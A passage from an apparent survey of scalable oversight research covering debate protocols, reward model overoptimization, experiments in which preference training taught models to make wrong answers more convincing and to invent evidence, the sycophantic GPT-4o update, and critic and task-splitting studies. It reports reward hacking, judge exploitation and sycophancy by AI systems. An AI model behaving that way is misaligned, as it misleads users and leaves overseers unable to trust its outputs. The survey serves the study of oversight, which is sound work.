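Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that amplification has the same weakness. Suppose a person wants to know whether a huge number is prime and asks copies of a model whether each of 100 ranges contains a factor. The model can't factor the number, so it answers "no factor here" each time. If the number is the product of two primes, at least 98 of the answers are right, yet the person concludes that the number is prime, and the model then learns to give that answer. Amplification has one advantage over debate, in that no opponent gains from splitting the question badly. A sensible person would ask about a primality test instead.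 But this requires knowing which subquestions the model can answer, and the person can't tell from a wrong answer that the split was bad.

Buhl and colleagues accordingly include a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before anyone can rely on it.

### Prover-estimator debate

One early idea was to test whether Alice can do what she claims. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which Bob multiplies two primes of his choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she bluffs. But she can say that she doesn't know, and nobody has worked out how to show that Bob's question is as hard as the original. For some problems, such as certain puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't make up a question whose answer he knows.

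In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
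3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice chooses one part, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that part, up to a fixed number of splits.
5. Alice says in which direction Bob's last probability is wrong, and a human judge decides whether the last part is true.

Alice can earn a reward at three points, and Bob loses whatever she gains. At the start, the system draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. After each split, the system calculates the probability for the whole implied by Bob's probabilities for the parts, and compares it with his earlier one. If the implied probability is higher, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she had said "too low" and loses the same amount if she had said "too high". The last reward is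 calculated in the same way, by comparing Bob's final probability with the judge's verdict. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, so Bob can't make up for a late mistake with small early gains.

Suppose there is one split and ρ is 4. The stakes are then 1/16 at the start, 1/4 after the split and 1 at the verdict. Alice defends the false claim by splitting it into 100 parts. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one part is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each part a 99% chance of being true, and his numbers are consistent. Alice earns nothing at the start or after the split. She then picks a part and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so Bob keeps her average gain at zero without knowing which part is false.

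An honest Alice must still be able to win. Suppose she says that most of 99 studies found a drug effective, and 66 of them did. If Bob is honest, he gives her claim a probability of 1, and she earns 1/16. If he gives it 0 but is then honest about the individual studies, she earns 1/4 for the inconsistency. To stay consistent, he has to pretend that 17 of the 66 studies are flawed without saying which, so he gives each of the 66 a probability of about 74%. Alice picks any one of them, the judge confirms it, and she earns about 0.26. Either way, Bob loses more by lying than the 1/16 he would have lost by being honest.

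### The theorem and the arguments it excludes

The first half of the theorem protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every part correctly and her splits are stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of splits, however much computing power Bob has. The second half limits a dishonest one. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward down to

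(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Together they imply that Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly, provided that Bob always adapts to her strategy. The conditions are demanding. With ρ at 4 and one split, a guarantee of more than 95% accuracy requires her splits to be stable on all but 1 in 1,600 questions, and the same goes for her ability to answer all the parts.

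A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the whole is wrong with probability at most ρε. Li and colleagues use the same ρ to measure sensitivity, so it is again about 4 for the drug example and 100 for an argument with 100 essential parts.

This rules out many good arguments. Suppose all 100 parts are true, ρ is still 4, and Bob lies using the same numbers as before. Alice picks a part, the judge confirms it, and she receives 0.01. An honest Bob would have had to give her 1/16, so he does better by lying. Setting ρ to 100 would make lying worse for him than honesty again, but it would also reduce the reward that honesty guarantees Alice to 1/10,000, a very weak training signal.

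So the protocol rejects the true argument along with the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and point out that Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes wrote that the protocol didn't solve her original examples, since her question had been how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and Irving agreed. One of her counterexamples, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. It may translate well but have no compact, stable argument that a given translation is right.

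The theorem has other limits. Irving explained in the same discussion that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments he can't defend against. This is less of a problem if both are copies of one model. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, which is about 10 billion for 10 parts and more than 10^90 for 100. Bob needed far less computation in the simple example above, but the general guarantee is useful only if each split has few parts.

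The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob. It constructs him step by step using the correct answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. They show that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability, and the corrected paper is from July 2026. Li and colleagues expect their own later protocol, which handles the same stable arguments, to be easier to train, because Bob's best strategy in it doesn't depend on what Alice does.

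### Is factoring still hard?

The example with prime numbers works only if factoring is hard. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that there was no known polynomial-time algorithm for it.

If someone found a fast way to factor, Bob could name the false range and the example would no longer work. The physics arguments would be unaffected, since they involve no cryptography. The theorem only compares Bob's computation with Alice's, so it doesn't assume that any particular problem is hard.

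### Training language models on the protocol

Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard tried to train models this way in *When Debate Fails*, presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and took their task from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended a claim that a certain answer was correct and split it into parts. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

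The estimator trained in every round and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, in line with the theory. Neither learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over up to 100 rounds, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. The larger models did little better, with prover rewards near zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

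Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions did not hold. The estimator's probabilities were poor, the splits were incoherent, the prover didn't learn to exploit the estimator's errors, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They call these failures structural rather than an effect of scale. Their evidence doesn't support this claim, and they themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes.

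The test is very weak evidence against the theorem, whose guarantee holds only if Alice can answer the parts of her own argument. A prover that writes irrelevant parts is far from meeting that condition. The training also differed from the protocol, because the estimator learned from the judge model's verdicts on individual parts, whereas in the protocol Bob receives only the opposite of Alice's reward and the judge rules on a single part. This difference should have made the estimator's job easier, so its failure suggests that the models were too weak for the task, regardless of the incentives.

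The results are more informative about how hard it may be to turn the theorem into a working method. The estimator was often wrong, so the prover could have earned reward, but training didn't teach it to earn any. Lechner and colleagues point out more generally that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't find it. But one set of runs with small models can't show whether stronger models would have the same trouble.

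The experiment also didn't test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and didn't measure obfuscation. They suggest first getting reliable verdicts and a well-calibrated estimator, and testing arguments with hidden flaws only once training works. Irving had written in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's post were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wanted new datasets built to look for them.

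## Preference training tested in experiments and in public use

Debate and amplification are still mostly research projects, but companies have built widely used products with preference training. The evidence on preference training therefore comes from public use as well as laboratory experiments.

### From video games to chatbots

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used the 2017 method to train language models to summarize text. In 2022 they used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows many kinds of written instructions. People compared two answers to the same request instead of two clips from a game, and the reward model learned to score a whole answer. InstructGPT also learned to imitate answers that people had written before it trained on the reward, which gave the policy a better start.

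Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewarding answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the company's published rules for model behaviour, and for being liked by users. OpenAI says the weights on these rewards shape the final model, but does not give the weights.

For mathematics problems, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Where no key exists, a language model can grade answers in place of people, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2022 to make a chatbot less harmful. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggested that AI feedback could become the dominant way to train on tasks without an answer key, with each generation of models judging the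 next. The judge would then be weaker than the model being trained, and in DeepMind's experiment the model being trained soon learned to exploit the judge.

### Optimizing a copy of the judge

Researchers would have to keep asking people to judge a policy's answers throughout training to find out when it starts to exploit its reward model's mistakes, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized policies against one of these smaller models, called the proxy, and measured how the gold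 score changed.

The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-N. In best-of-N, the policy drafts N answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected "A sponge" from ten drafts, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 drafts, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

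Single questions are noisy, but the averages follow a smooth curve. Gao and his co-authors measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score R, counted from the starting policy, is approximately

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

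The constant α describes the initial gain and β the damage from optimizing too hard. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With 1,000 drafts this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, and its square root, d, is 2.43. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. With ten drafts it is 0.83, and it peaks at 1.00 with about 150. With 60,000 drafts it falls to 0.66, although the proxy score would keep rising.

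Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent improvement is noise but the other half is real, so the gold score keeps rising.

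Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Here it had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspect this depends on the settings. They expect fresh comparisons to help more. By their formula, moving the same distance from the starting policy in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final score. They did not test this prediction, but it fits the 2017 finding that people need to keep answering questions during training.

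One result offers limited reassurance about supervising stronger systems. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, however, and considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

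### What more comparisons buy

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

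Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from a thousand to a million would raise it by only 41%.

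The pattern also suggests optimizing further as the number of comparisons, M, increases, so that the divergence grows with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, which for best-of-N means choosing from about ten times as many drafts.

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, the square root did significantly better when the labels had no noise. The pattern roughly held when noise changed a third of the labels. The theory behind it assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data, but all the test questions in the experiments were new, so the reward models could only succeed by generalizing.

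These experiments involve no people. They measure how a policy exploits the difference between a reward model and its source of labels, but not the difference between those labels and what people want. The riddle shows both differences. From 30,000 drafts, the proxy selected "A pothole is a structural vulnerability", followed by an explanation of how water damages roads, and the gold model scored this answer above "A sponge".

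### Wrong answers that look better

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to study whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot.

The reading task came from QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it on two reward models, one learned from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a model wrote short programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no learned reward. The researchers used these tests as a stand-in for human evaluators because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on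 a few simple tests of their own. The test results correlated with people's judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten university students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions per task, didn't know which model had produced each answer, and earned more for correct judgments.

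| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

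However, correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop for the general reward model. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Before training, the reading model often started by arguing for one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. After training, the programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of them.

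The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When the researchers trained the model on the true answers instead, correctness rose and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier detector of this kind had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model they studied.

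### The dispute over the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment and found that, after training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. They traced this to the training code, which cut off each story after a few hundred words. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument.

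The policy therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward couldn't favour right answers. Training could only improve how the arguments sounded.

Chandna and his co-authors reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result may depend on the older model or on other details.

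A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They write that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. The critics object that the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

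The critics are right that the reading experiment does not show what well-run preference training does, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the text from the model. But their criticism does not change the results with human evaluators, who accepted many more of the trained model's wrong answers even though they could consult the passage. The rerun does not settle whether proper training makes mistakes more convincing. The trained model still got 28% of questions wrong, but the rerun included no human evaluators, so nobody measured how persuasive those answers were.

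Scalable oversight has to deal with judges who can't check the answer, and the reward model without the story is an extreme example. The analogy fails for the policy, because this one usually couldn't find the right answer, whereas a policy stronger than its judge presumably could.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (pieces of words or code), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

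### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

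In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

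OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its checks before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, and a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on any test of whether they are pleased.

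The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

The incident shows that a reward based on approval can contribute to a serious fault in a major product, and that a competent developer can overlook it. It can't show how often this happens, because companies have little reason to describe faults that nobody noticed. It is also weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the suspected mechanism theoretically and gives conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over to the reward and then to the model's behaviour.

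The case is also weak evidence about systems that are stronger than their supervisors, because anyone who looked for the flattery could see it. OpenAI reversed the update within days. Users rating one reply at a time had less chance to notice a pattern, but that was a problem with what the ratings captured more than with the users' ability.

A case from 2026 shows that even a visible error can last a long time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins far more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 80 times as many mentions as other responses. The habit then spread to the other personalities.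 Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that rewarded quirks can spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, after GPT-5.4, and removed the faulty reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit. Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a subtler bias, such as a preference for confident wording, could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

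### Critics for the evaluators

In the first step of recursive reward modelling, a model points out flaws that evaluators would miss. The evaluators then write better labels, and the rest of preference training can stay the same.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. For example, one summary described a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. The researchers also had people plant a flaw in each of a set of deliberately misleading summaries, and evaluators found these about 50% more often with help.

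Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to tell that an answer was flawed with their ability to say what the flaw was, and found no clear sign that the second was catching up with the first as models grew. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that never reaches the evaluator.

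Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that learned to write critiques through preference training. To make the critiques easier to judge, the researchers had contractors insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's code, record what they had changed, and check that an existing critic missed the error at least some of the time. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code. Since they knew of at least one bug, they could tell which critiques had found it.

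Both CriticGPT and a version of ChatGPT given suitable instructions but no extra training caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were experienced contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These errors were easier for people to find, since someone had already caught each one.

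The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6% of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helps reviewers, because only the 24% is limited to answers the critic had flagged. But the flagging is itself useful to a developer who wants to know which labels to recheck.

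The main drawback is that critics report bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT but much more than people. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both the real one and a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that can favour longer or more cautious critiques, but they don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, mostly by keeping or deleting its comments, found about as many problems as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Their critiques were also much more thorough than those of contractors working without help. However, they still reported more false problems than unaided contractors did, so they did not catch all of the model's false reports.

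These studies measure whether critics help people find flaws, but neither trained a new policy on the improved labels to see whether it became better or less misleading. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They point out that this could be wrong if critics make consistent mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit much more easily than random ones. Their tests also used short pieces of code, whereas many serious bugs involve interactions between distant parts of a program.

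Results from 2026 suggest a further limit, although they come from AI judges instead of people. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gould and colleagues found that a critic's comments improved accuracy, but that optimizing the critic to win added little.

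## Tests of splitting hard tasks into easier ones

The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification did not test whether people can split up real tasks, because a hand-written program did the splitting. Ought, a non-profit research organization, tried to find out. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a problem through people or models who each handle only a small piece. Language models were still too weak to take part, so Ought used people and limited how much each person could read or do.

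### Ninety seconds on a question, ten minutes on a program

In late 2018, groups of seven to ten volunteers from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations tried to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, a volunteer had 90 seconds to answer a question or hand subquestions to others. Ought (2018) reported that questions one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions. Ought expected the groups to become reliable with more time and practice, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

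Splitting tasks slowly may be acceptable if a model can learn shortcuts from the answers, as the 2018 paper argued, but someone would still have to do the slow work often enough to produce the training data.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from the same autumn, which recruited 103 programmers to solve math problems from the website Project Euler, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

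That comparison is rough, because some problems got far more attention than others and some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably less efficient".

In the longest relay, a one-line bug survived to the last of 41 players because it was hard to understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled ten-page documents that sometimes took the whole turn to read and gave no clear next step. The same participant made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for primes. Players could manage small pieces once someone had divided the task well, but finding a bug often required understanding the whole program.

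The relay is also a loose imitation of amplification, because its players worked in sequence on one shared document, whereas amplification gives separate subquestions to separate copies of the model.

### Judges who could read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the work of checking answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subquestions, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

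In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible false one, though neither could forge a quotation. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Whenever the experts disagreed about the answer to a question, a new judge with the same limits decided who was right, and could ask further questions.

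These trees also became too large. If every judge used all six questions, three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. After more than two months, 22 people had worked on 42 subquestions in one real tree without finishing it. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore. This made the game much like debate and gave it one of debate's weaknesses, because an honest expert has to know which branch contains the flaw.

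Ought hoped players would discover good ways of splitting questions as they tried to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited album reviews and the rules of the game. In October 2019, Ought wrote that it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought's last experiment of this kind, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler and used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An employee who had read a review made a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second employee chose quotations to rebut each step. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

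| What judges saw | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 |
| The claim with quotations | 33 of 51 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 34 of 49 |

Splitting the argument into subclaims therefore led to almost the same accuracy as just showing the judges some evidence. Even these figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. With other reasonable rules, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell to 55–59%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method "brittle".

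Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the review could tell, since one character had finished college, but no short quotation settled it. In another case, the subclaims left out part of the main claim. The rebuttal couldn't point this out because it had to be a quotation, and there was no text to quote for the missing part.

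Longer rebuttals and larger trees might have fixed some of this, but Ought didn't test them before it ended these experiments and moved on to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai found the results not very conclusive. This is fair, because the claims came from employees who knew the study's purpose and had picked claims that suited short arguments. The results are weak evidence against splitting tasks in general, but they show that it was hard to make splitting work on a one-page film review.

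### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested splitting on whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued upwards until one summary covered the book. This usually took four levels. At each level, the model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which provided some of the story so far.

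The training followed the same steps as InstructGPT's, with people writing and comparing individual summaries at every level. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed between levels. The labellers judged a summary only against the text it directly summarized. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made up of summaries.

Splitting book summarization into small tasks saved labellers a great deal of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, together more than 50 times as long as a small task. Labellers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 small judgments.

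For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse, and they often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level. This can happen when errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose that at each of four levels, 90% of a summary's statements are faithful to the text it summarizes, and no later level repairs an error. A labeller comparing any summary with that text would find it 90% faithful, but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the statements in the final summary would be true to the book.

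Some errors began at the lowest level, where the model had too little context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level had no way to notice the mistake. Information was also lost from one level to the next. If a novel builds up resentment through dozens of small incidents, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though together they are a main theme.

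The errors also made supervision worse. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal was noisiest near the top of the tree. Models trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The final large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and his colleagues couldn't identify why. They think it might have helped to let labellers consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but their models couldn't read enough text for this.

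This method of summarizing books is now obsolete. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, about twice the length of an average book in OpenAI's training set. For longer material, most systems use compaction, in which a model summarizes what it has read whenever its context window fills up, and no person checks the intermediate summaries. The experiment still matters for oversight because it trained a large model on the judgments of people who relied on that model's earlier summaries. It showed that people can supervise the summarizing of books they don't have time to read, though the results were mediocre and the labellers wrote better summaries than the model.

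### Judging a critique of a critique

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, divide evaluation into successive critiques. They suggest that if an answer is too hard to judge, a critique of it may be easier to judge, and a critique of that critique easier still. One person compares two answers and writes a critique with a verdict. The next person compares two such critiques, with the original answers at hand, and so on. The critics don't compete, and each can reject everything that came before.

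Wen, Lou and colleagues first tried this with 32 graduates on five sets of 64 exam questions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for single answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A third round of critiques, which they tried on two of the sets, raised the mathematics accuracy to 94%.

Much of the improvement over single answers comes from having more people work on each question. A critique of critiques takes roughly as much work as five separate answers, and a majority vote of five answers was right 82% of the time in mathematics. Across the five exams, critiques of critiques scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher than single answers but only 2 to 9 points higher than majority votes, and with 64 questions, 2 points is about one question.

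The researchers then had the same people judge AI models on questions too hard for most of those people. Everyone saw the same material, so the gap was in ability. On an English exam, people working alone got 34% right, while the larger of two Qwen models got 66%.

| What people judged | English exam | Mathematics exam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they answered alone) | 34% | 44% |
| The model's answers | 67% | 69% |
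| Its critiques of those answers | 64% | 70% |
| Its critiques of the critiques | 72% | 66% |

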